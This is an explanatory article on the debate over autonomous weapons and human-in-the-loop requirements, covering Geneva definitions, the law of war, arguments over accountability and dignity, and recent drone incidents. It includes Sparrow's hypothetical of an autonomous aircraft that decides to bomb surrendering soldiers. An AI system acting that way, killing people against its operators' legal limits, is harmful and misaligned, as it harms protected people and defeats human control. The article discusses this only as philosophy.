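# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military AI and the debate over autonomous weapons

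## What an autonomous weapon is and where a human can stand in an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples range from the automatic guns that have protected warships from missiles for decades to new drones that use onboard software to search the ground for vehicles and dive at one that matches a stored pattern. A weapon that flies without a crew is not necessarily autonomous. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) contrasts autonomous weapons with remotely operated drones, whose operators can make every decision about targets and force.

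Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many of those governments, along with humanitarian organisations and campaigners, want a person to keep control over each use of force, a demand usually called "a human in the loop". The talks have produced an agreed description of the weapons but no treaty. In November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

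An attack consists of many steps, and people and software can divide them in many ways. The phrase "in the loop" suggests instead that there is a single place where a person is either present or absent.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy missile launcher hidden in ten square kilometres of farmland. The army has a drone with a camera, a computer and an explosive charge.

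| Step | What software can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scan the video for anything that resembles a military vehicle | Set the area, the time limit and the type of target |
| Identify | Compare the object with a stored profile of the launcher | Study the image, check it against other intelligence, reject the match |
| Track | Keep the camera on the vehicle as it moves | Watch for changes, such as civilians coming close |
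| Select | Pick this vehicle from several candidates | Make the choice, or fix the rule for choosing in advance |
| Approve | Release the drone to attack once the match passes a preset threshold, if the design allows that | Authorise the attack, refuse it or ask for a second look |
| Strike | Steer the drone into the vehicle | Call the attack off, while the radio link and the time last |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Judge the result, order another strike, investigate a mistake |

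Software can take part in every step in the table. Diplomats use the term "critical functions" only for selecting a target and applying force to it, and the debate is about who performs those two. A drone that flies itself to the farmland and then waits for orders has a lot of autonomy, but not in the critical functions.

Real procedures are longer and messier than the table. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how NATO doctrine treats selection as a process in which staff start with a pool of candidate targets and repeatedly narrow it using operational and legal criteria. He concludes that even a truly autonomous weapon does not do all of the selecting. An officer who orders a search for launchers has already chosen the category of target, and the drone then picks out a particular launcher. Sari expects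 autonomous weapons to perform only tasks late in the process, such as matching an object against a profile, because a drone has far less computing power and information than a headquarters.

That late task matters a great deal, though. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates such a weapon does not know specifically whom or what it will strike, or precisely where and when. The officer in the example knows that a launcher will probably blow up, but finds out only afterwards whether it was the one behind the barn or one parked outside a clinic.

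### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where the person stands in an attack. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, defines them in the usual way. They are easiest to understand using the launcher strike.

With a human in the loop, the drone finds the launcher, sends the operator a picture and keeps circling. It cannot attack until the operator approves. With a human on the loop, the drone sends the picture and begins its attack, while the operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the operator launches the drone towards the farmland, and after that nobody approves the attack, watches it or can stop it.

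With a human "in the loop", a weapon waits for the operator's approval before attacking, while with a human "on the loop", it attacks unless the operator stops it. Under supervision, an attack therefore goes ahead if the operator is too distracted, overloaded or unsure to act. This makes supervision a weaker safeguard than approval, but it lets the weapon respond much faster.

Ukraine's Avengers software, as The Cipher Brief describes it, picks out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people then validate the targets and allocate munitions. The country's Octopus interceptor drone, by contrast, is meant to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The argument for Octopus is that when dozens of attack drones arrive together, waiting for approvals can lead to more deaths than it prevents. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive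 allows for the same reasoning by permitting weapons that select and engage targets under an operator's supervision for urgent defence, especially of bases and vehicles facing attacks meant to overwhelm them.

A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it attacks without waiting for human approval, although people often use "autonomous" to mean only "out of the loop". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are not agreed legal categories; the degree of human control depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether an operator can step in before the strike. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. In July 2026, operators reportedly directed a Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software then chose what to hit.

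### Software that only recommends targets

Avengers is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. Such systems find, rank or recommend targets for people who then decide on the attack. Sari distinguishes the two by what applies the force. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, so it is legally a weapon and the rules on weapons govern it, while a decision-support system informs someone else's decision. The ICRC makes the same distinction, saying that software can feed information to a weapon without making the weapon autonomous, provided a human decision-maker comes between them.

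Every decision-support system formally keeps a human in the loop, but these systems are still part of the debate because what separates them from autonomous weapons depends entirely on the person reviewing their output. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, especially under time pressure. If an analyst approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has in effect selected the target, and nearby civilians are no safer than they would be under an autonomous weapon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that some participants therefore want the Geneva talks to include these systems, with Israel's reported use of them in Gaza as the leading example. SIPRI also observed that the description of autonomous weapons in an earlier Geneva draft would not cover them.

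There are still reasons to treat decision-support software and autonomous weapons as separate classes. An analyst can refuse the software's recommendation, but nobody can intervene once an unsupervised drone is on its way. Decision-support software can also help protect civilians. The ICRC mentions tools that gather public information about where civilians are, or that suggest the means of attack likely to harm the fewest of them. How much protection the analyst adds is an empirical question about how people respond to the software's recommendations.

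### Older autonomous weapons

Autonomy in weapons and unease about it both predate artificial intelligence. The landmine is the simplest case, with one sensor and one rule. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once an engagement begins, according to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. That covers nearly everything in the table above. The crew gives its approval earlier, by switching the gun to automatic mode, and that approval covers whatever then flies at the ship in a threatening way. A fast missile leaves only seconds to respond, so nobody could usefully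 approve each shot.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, goes further. A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles while it searches for a target. Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on their source. Its operators choose the area but need not know which radar it will find there. Sensor-fused munitions work similarly over a smaller area, firing at vehicles that their sensors detect, and some anti-ship missiles fly to a stretch of sea and pick one vessel from several. But a missile that only stays locked on to the tank its gunner chose falls outside the ICRC's definition, however advanced its guidance.

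In practice, these weapons differ in how tightly their users restrict them. Phalanx sits on a ship, fires at a narrow class of objects and has a crew nearby who can switch it off. A mine may lie in a field for years and explode under anyone. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally restrict today's autonomous weapons much as they do Phalanx, using them against missiles, radars or warships, keeping them away from civilians and having an operator supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to write treaties specifically about them.

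Most of the older systems also use simple, rule-based software. The ICRC stresses that a weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI, and that using AI does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous. It is worried about the shift towards machine-learning software whose effects are harder to predict, and towards more kinds of targets in places where civilians live.

### How Geneva and the Red Cross define the weapon

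The definition of an autonomous weapon matters because any future ban or restriction will apply only to weapons that meet it. Britain's lack of an official definition became a point of dispute in a 2023 House of Lords inquiry.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It uses "without human intervention" to mean that, after a person activates the weapon, force is triggered by sensor information that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this type of definition the predominant view.

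The Geneva wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on these weapons under the CCW. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a description of a *lethal* autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by Sari on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the system consists of one or more weapons and other technology "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator stepping in, and of causing "loss of life" by doing so. This wording differs from the ICRC's definition in several places.

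One is the word "identifying". An earlier Geneva draft had only "select and engage", like the ICRC's definition, and the word "identify" became one of the most debated points of the September 2025 session, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts. The worry was that requiring an extra function would narrow the definition. If an officer tells a drone what a launcher looks like, a government could argue that the officer did the identifying and that the drone is therefore not autonomous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that when the chair put the word back, he added a clause to address this concern. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the clause provided that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

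Another question is how specific a human choice must be to take a weapon out of the class of autonomous weapons. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair distinguished between personnel determining a group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and naming a category for the system to search. This implies that a drone sent against five tanks an officer has already located may fall outside the Geneva description, even though its software picks which of the five to hit. The ICRC's definition makes no such allowance for groups, so on a strict reading that drone still selects its target.

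"Loss of life" also seems to make the definition narrower than the ICRC's, which includes weapons that destroy only objects, but "capable of" removes much of that difference. The chair put on record that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter, only what it can do. A gun like Phalanx, built mainly to stop missiles, would then seem to qualify if it can also bring down a crewed aircraft.

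Sari thinks "capable of" may cover more than the diplomats intended. Previous drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded parts such as a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, a second system may check it and any of several weapons may strike, in combinations that change by the hour. Read literally, the text could make each of those parts a component of an autonomous weapon, and perhaps oblige states to give each one the legal review that new weapons require. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. If Sari is right, the text could cover some of the decision-support software that the earlier drafts left out, as part of a larger system.

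### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, whichever definition is adopted. Three of its duties come up throughout the debate, and the missile launcher can illustrate each.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian property. An attacker may target the launcher but not a grain lorry of the same size and shape on the next farm. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Destroying the launcher in an empty field would satisfy this rule, but destroying it beside a full apartment block may be unlawful. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to check that the target is what they think it is.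 An operator who sees a school bus passing the launcher must delay the attack if it is possible to wait a minute.

These duties bind people and states, not machines. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come before anyone knows which object the weapon will hit. Sari reports that the ICRC's position is that the operator must finish checking the target before launch, but argues that this cannot be done in full. Checking a target involves gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object can lawfully be attacked and identifying the specific object. The last step has to wait until the weapon has found something. The same problem affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm around a launcher without knowing where it is.

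## Why advocates insist that a human decide, and what their critics answer

Having to judge a strike in advance is only one of several objections that advocates of human control raise. Some would count against autonomous weapons even if the software never made a mistake, while others would weaken if the software improved or if armies used it only where there are no civilians.

The main organisations on this side ask for less than human approval of every shot. The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, told the news agency AFP this in an interview carried in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He considers the risks of missile defences on warships relatively limited. His colleague Cordula Droege also rejects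 a total ban and wants a treaty with red lines, above all against machines targeting human beings, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty that covers policing as well as war. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that inherently operate without meaningful human control. Control is meaningful if a person has enough knowledge, time and authority to affect the outcome of an attack. All other autonomous weapons would need such control, which limits on area, time and type of target could help to provide. Human Rights Watch also co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 groups that campaigns for the same treaty.

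### Doubt and proportionality

The legal argument begins with the law of war, which requires an attacker to decide whether a person's status is too uncertain to shoot them and whether the attack would be proportionate. Both judgements depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, and software only compares sensor data with patterns. Advocates conclude that a person has to make these judgements. Human Rights Watch argued this in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* and has since added that police officers can read someone's intentions partly because they relate to that person as a fellow human being. A man sprinting towards a missile launcher, for example, may belong to its crew, or he may be running to his child, who is playing behind it.

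Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, replied to the 2012 report in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argues that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers can still be lawful where there are no civilians to hit by mistake, such as against a tank formation in remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly accuses critics of misunderstanding the duty of distinction.

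Schmitt thinks that where civilians are present, software could calculate how likely someone is to be a lawful target. The likelihood would fall if sensors detected a child and rise if they detected someone firing a weapon. People would decide how much doubt should stop an attack, and could tolerate more on an active battlefield than in a quiet town. The legal test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and Schmitt concedes that turning human reasonableness into an algorithm will be very difficult.

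Civilian harm is the easier half of the proportionality judgement to automate, because armed forces already estimate it with a standard procedure that software could run. The procedure considers the weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the state of the war. In Schmitt's example, destroying a command post would probably kill five civilians, and the military gain would be greater early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. He doubted that machines would soon assess this well, so he proposed that a person set a cautious maximum of civilian harm for each type of target in advance. The weapon could then raise that limit somewhat if it found a concentration of tanks, and adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

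Schmitt's solution keeps the human judgement but moves it to before the launch. That works as long as the situation stays roughly as expected, which becomes less likely the longer the weapon operates. Suppose an officer launches a drone to destroy missile launchers and accepts up to two civilian deaths for each one because they are firing on a city. Four hours later the enemy has run out of missiles and is negotiating a surrender. Two deaths may now be excessive, but the drone is still searching under the old limit.

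Critics also object to the standard that advocates apply. Schmitt notes that the law requires attackers to be reasonable, not perfect. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, partly because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, contends that well-designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators can improve the ethical use of force, which would make a ban counterproductive. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, worry about accountability but acknowledge that drone pilots slow down and make errors when they are tired, distressed or overloaded, and that AI is immune to these conditions.

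If Arkin is right, the legal argument will hold only until the technology improves. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a commentary from an American think tank, identified this as a problem for any ban that depends on the current state of technology. Schmitt's argument is also dated. He called a ban premature because no such weapon had got past the design stage, but autonomous drones have since killed people.

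Schmitt also cites the rule that attackers must choose the means likely to harm the fewest civilians, provided they lose no military advantage by it. If an operator-controlled drone could destroy the launcher with less danger to civilians and no significant extra risk to the operator, the law already forbids sending the autonomous one. But if the autonomous drone would endanger civilians less, a ban on it would leave the army free to use the more harmful weapon. Crootof (2015) similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* that the important question is how to regulate the use of these weapons, not whether they are unlawful in themselves.

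### Human judgement under fire

The legal argument assumes that people judge well in combat, and Schmitt gives two examples in which they did not. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The official investigation suggested that stress may have played a major role, along with an unconscious tendency to make the data fit an expected story. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

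In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet.

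Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse their sensors. But he argues that soldiers in a war-damaged street have to infer intent. A child crouching at the roadside may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He thinks that software can only match such scenes to statistical patterns, and that more data and computing power won't fix this.

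Ramos's own story is poor evidence for that conclusion. He had experienced men, good equipment and several inputs that agreed, and he still made an identification error. He thinks software might have helped there by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. The examples of the child and the window support him better, but they show how hard the judgement is without showing how often soldiers get it right. To settle the question, we would need error rates for soldiers and for software faced with the same scenes.

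Reed, a second veteran, describes acts of restraint in *Keep the Human in the Loop*. In the Iraqi village of Tarmiyah in 2009, he held a machine gun through a twenty-minute firefight with a house full of women and children in his sector, and he never fired. In Ukraine in 2022, he asked permission to drop a grenade from a drone on a Russian observation post. His platoon commander refused, saying that the Russians would take revenge and that nobody needed to die. The post was presumably a lawful target, so software that checked only legality would have allowed the strike. The commander's judgement went beyond what the law requires, and the legal argument alone doesn't capture its value.

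Reed doesn't claim that people reliably show such restraint. He recalls a newspaper report in which a former member of his unit in Ukraine described the shooting of bound prisoners. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed describes a conversation at a drone school near Kyiv about attacking medical evacuations. Some students treated uncertainty about who was a medic as permission to strike. Reed admits that medics are very hard to tell from other soldiers through a narrow drone feed, since medics may carry light weapons and ordinary soldiers also carry stretchers.

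In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller sides with the critics, complaining that opponents of autonomous weapons fetishize the human. Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Bo accuse him in turn of being too optimistic about technology. Much of this dispute compares a machine with an unaided soldier. This is often the wrong comparison, because an army with software good enough to pick targets alone could usually give it to an operator who keeps the final say. Advocates of human control then need to show only that the operator improves on the software, which is easier than showing that soldiers judge well by themselves. But operators can misread accurate computers, as the Vincennes crew did.

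The legal argument still has force in crowded places where the possible targets are people, but little at sea or against missiles. Identifying a lawful target in a crowd depends on judging behaviour and intent, and neither Schmitt nor Arkin demonstrates that software can do this.

### Who answers for the deaths

Ramos told his commander at once that he had decided to give the order to fire and was responsible for it. When an autonomous weapon fires, there may be nobody who can honestly say they made the decision and are responsible for it.

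Sparrow (2007), an Australian philosopher, argues in *Killer Robots* against any use of autonomous weapons. He holds that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death in it. If a weapon truly chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly be held responsible for its choices, so using it is wrong. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

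The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits. The system also learns from experience, so it may later make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer knowingly took a risk, much as an artillery officer does when some shells may land wide. But if the aircraft really does choose its own targets, the officer is blamed for a choice the officer did not make. Holding the machine itself responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable weapon will have.

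Sparrow compares autonomous weapons most closely to child soldiers. A child can act independently enough that the adult who gave the order is not in control, but is too young to bear full moral responsibility. Sparrow accepts that an army could fill this gap in responsibility by declaring that the commander always answers for the weapon, but he argues that this would be unfair to the commander.

Human Rights Watch argues, more practically, that prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine the operator could not understand, and that victims would face legal obstacles in suing the developers. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

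Schmitt replies that a human can still be responsible for a strike that no human controlled, because someone programs the weapon and someone orders its use. An operator who sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers into an area where they mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does a commander who orders it. Commanders are also liable if they knew about such an attack in advance and failed to stop it, or learned of it later and failed to hold anyone to account. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow directly, arguing that members of the military chain of command can share the responsibility. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.

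These replies cover recklessness well, but not a weapon that passed its tests, was used in a suitable place and then did something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The state may owe compensation, but no individual has committed a crime. Some philosophers suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever such a weapon does. That would give the victims' families someone to blame, but it would not make that person at fault.

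Human error can leave a similar gap in responsibility, and Sparrow allows for accidents in war. He objects to weapons that, by their nature, typically leave nobody responsible. Whether autonomous weapons do this depends on how unpredictable they are. The aircraft in his example understands its situation and acts for its own reasons. Today's drones do not, and Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery. A drone that dives at whatever matches a stored image of a launcher still seems closer to a shell than to a child soldier. The responsibility argument therefore becomes stronger only as users become less able to foresee what their weapons will do.

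Human approval would not fully solve Sparrow's problem either. He describes a fighter pilot who sees only icons that software has already labelled as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for the result if the labels are wrong.

### Killing by profile

According to the dignity argument, anyone who kills a person owes that person recognition as a human being whose life has value. A weapon that fires because sensor data fit a profile cannot give that recognition. On this view, killing people this way is wrong even if every target is an enemy soldier and the software is always right.

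Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that people cannot legitimately delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. The Holy See has made the moral case in Geneva, and Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical in 2026 that warned against handing moral choices to software. Reed recounts that US Vice President JD Vance, who had read the encyclical, told Air Force cadets that humans must make decisions over life and death. Human Rights Watch calls reducing people to data points "digital dehumanization", and Gisel objects to it in similar terms.

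Sparrow's early paper makes the related argument that if nobody takes responsibility for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, we treat them like vermin. He returned to the idea in *Robots and Respect*, and *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) rejects it. According to the reply, Sparrow's argument requires that using autonomous weapons be less respectful to the enemy than using accepted ones, and this difference is illusory. A gun crew firing at map coordinates ten kilometres away never sees the people it kills. Shells and mines don't recognise anyone's humanity, and it is hard to see how a soldier killed by a shell benefits from a human having fired it.

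The comparison with mines helps critics less than it seems to, because many people regard anti-personnel mines as unacceptable, and Sparrow suggests that part of what is wrong with them is that nobody decides who dies. The comparison with artillery is stronger. An advocate can answer that an artillery officer at least decides to fire on the soldiers in a particular trench, whereas someone launching an autonomous weapon chooses only a category of target. But armies also shell crossroads at night in case someone is using them, and anyone who accepts that practice will have trouble explaining why a drone that searches the same crossroads for soldiers is worse.

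The scope of the dignity argument is also unclear. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would still let armies use autonomous drones against vehicles. But when a drone destroys a tank, the crew die because their vehicle fits a profile. If killing soldiers by profile insults their dignity, it seems odd that being inside a tank would change that. A ban on targeting people may still be sensible, since people are harder than tanks to identify correctly and can surrender, but those reasons are legal and practical and don't depend on dignity.

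The dignity argument does not depend on how accurate a weapon is, so no test result could refute it. Critics point out that soldiers and police officers commit atrocities too. Human Rights Watch replies that people can respect the rights of others and can understand the consequences when they fail to, while a machine can do neither. This reply will not persuade someone who judges weapons only by how many people they wrongly kill, because the disagreement is about what people owe to those they kill.

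### Not knowing what the weapon will hit

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), the central challenge with these weapons is that their effects are difficult to anticipate and limit. People can obey the law only if they can foresee and control a weapon's effects, so they should not use a weapon whose effects they can't foresee well enough.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the circumstances of an attack rather than from the software. Gisel gives the example of a soldier who surrenders or is badly hurt after someone activates the weapon but before it strikes. The law now protects that soldier, but the weapon may not detect the change. He also mentions radar-seeking loitering munitions, which may correctly find a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use.

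Learning software can also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes whose behaviour responds to countless features of their surroundings. Zampaglione and colleagues warn of emergent behaviour, in which parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody programmed or can readily explain. Such a weapon may do well in every test and still react badly to something the testers didn't think to include.

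Around late 2024, a swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, November 2026). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By his account, the user knows what will happen to anyone in the area but not who is there, so the legality of the attack depends on what the user found out before launch and on whether anyone else could wander in.

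The other case is the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia of 6 July 2026. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that the drones' software was trained to target fuel canisters, which the attackers had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, though the civilians were not the target.

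On this account the drone missed its target, as shells do, rather than mistaking people for canisters. An officer could easily have foreseen that explosions near a petrol station in a city might kill civilians, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. The attack is therefore stronger evidence of bad human decisions before launch than of mysterious software. But the operators had no control over the drones once the attack began. With a working video link, someone might have seen the three people and steered the drone away.

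Critics reply that no weapon is fully predictable. An attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, and armies can restrict an autonomous weapon until its effects are about as foreseeable as those of other weapons. Schmitt discusses confining weapons to a fixed area or period for this purpose.

Advocates largely agree about the remedy. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses limits on the scale of an attack, the types of target, when and where it takes place and the number of engagements, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch also asked negotiators to restore a requirement that users find the weapon's effects adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The disagreement is over whether states need a new treaty to make armies follow these rules.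 The critics' reply weakens this argument less than the others, but the argument supports restrictions on the weapon more directly than it supports having a person approve each strike.

### Dangers beyond the single strike

Other objections concern what happens to war and politics once these weapons are common.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they make war easier to start. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers will die, and using machines reduces those deaths. Sparrow names the wish to avoid politically unacceptable casualties as a main reason for military interest in uncrewed aircraft. But remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles have the same effect, so requiring a human in the loop would not solve the problem. Keeping soldiers alive is also a benefit that a government fighting a justified war would reasonably want.

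Accidental escalation is a risk more specific to autonomy. If two rival navies had autonomous boats patrolling the same strait, one boat's software could misread a manoeuvre and fire. The other side's boats could return fire within a second, and both fleets would be fighting before any officer knew why. Requiring human approval would slow this down and give someone the chance to recognise a mistake. Critics can again point to the Vincennes, whose crew opened fire under pressure with people fully in charge. They also doubt that restraint by one side would last, and Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that adversaries may not accept the limits the United States adopts.

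The last danger is that a few people could kill on a large scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned that a small group could launch enormous numbers of weapons that need no human supervision. Massacres and violent crackdowns are usually harder to carry out because they take many people, some of whom may refuse. Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, gives the example of the 2011 uprising in Egypt. President Hosni Mubarak fell after the army made clear that it would not fire on protesters, and Roth suggests that he might have stayed in power with autonomous weapons. Gisel also fears what rights abusers would do with them.

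Schmitt answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that emotions also drive people to atrocity, as they did in Rwanda and the Balkans. That is true, and it means that nobody can count on soldiers to refuse. But the possibility of refusal still has some value, because a ruler who needs thousands of willing soldiers faces a risk that a ruler with thousands of drones does not. That risk depends on how many people's cooperation the ruler needs. A rule that a human must be in the loop would offer the protesters almost no protection if a single loyal officer could satisfy it by approving strikes for a thousand drones.

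### Where a person must decide and where limits are enough

Two missions help separate these arguments. In the first, an officer sends the drone to spend thirty minutes searching deserted farmland for missile launchers. In the second, the officer sends it to spend a day searching an inhabited town for enemy infantry.

Limits set before launch can answer most of the objections to the first mission. The officer can make one proportionality judgement that will probably still be right half an hour later, can foresee roughly what the drone will do and can fairly answer for the result. If tests have shown how the software behaves, this satisfies the predictability argument and most of the responsibility argument. A way to call the drone off would be a useful extra precaution, but a person need not approve the strike.

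In the second mission, by contrast, the important facts emerge only at the moment of attack. A man in a doorway may be fighting, surrendering or hanging out washing, and no instruction given that morning could settle which. Here the legal argument does call for a person to decide each strike, but only provisionally. If software alone handled such scenes better than an operator using the same software, the argument would no longer apply. The predictability argument also supports requiring a person, because a day in a changing town is too long and varied for anyone to foresee what the drone will meet.

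According to the dignity argument, the second mission would be wrong however accurate the drone became. Strictly applied, the argument requires more than human approval, because an operator who clicks on a coloured box without considering the person inside it gives that person no more recognition than the software does. This helps to explain why the ICRC and Human Rights Watch want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would not accept an operator's approval of each strike as enough.

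A supervisor who can halt the firing may be enough to prevent escalation if the exchange is slow enough to interrupt. Officers can also restrict a weapon in advance to defending its own ship. Preventing mass repression would require either many people who are able to refuse or a ban on the weapons. Governments would find it easier to start wars in which none of their own soldiers die, and neither human approval nor limits set before launch would change that.

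## What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners began asking for "meaningful human control" to rule out arrangements in which a person is in the loop but has little influence over who dies, such as when an operator simply clicks on everything a computer marks as a target. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons.

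In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was hard to reconcile with this. It described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the controlling system properly assessed the law's requirements. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 (2013) called on the government to explain what it meant by human control. That June, a minister told the Commons that a person always sets the parameters of a weapon's automatic mode (Hansard, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 did not accept this as enough, because somebody sets parameters, however loosely,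 for every autonomous weapon.

The group asked instead for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects there and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several targets, but control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon went on to make further attacks that each required a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

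Other people soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that the shorter phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. These are very different demands. For example, a navy can test, guard and arm a missile and decide when to launch it, yet have no control over which of five ships it hits.

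### Why pressing a button is not enough

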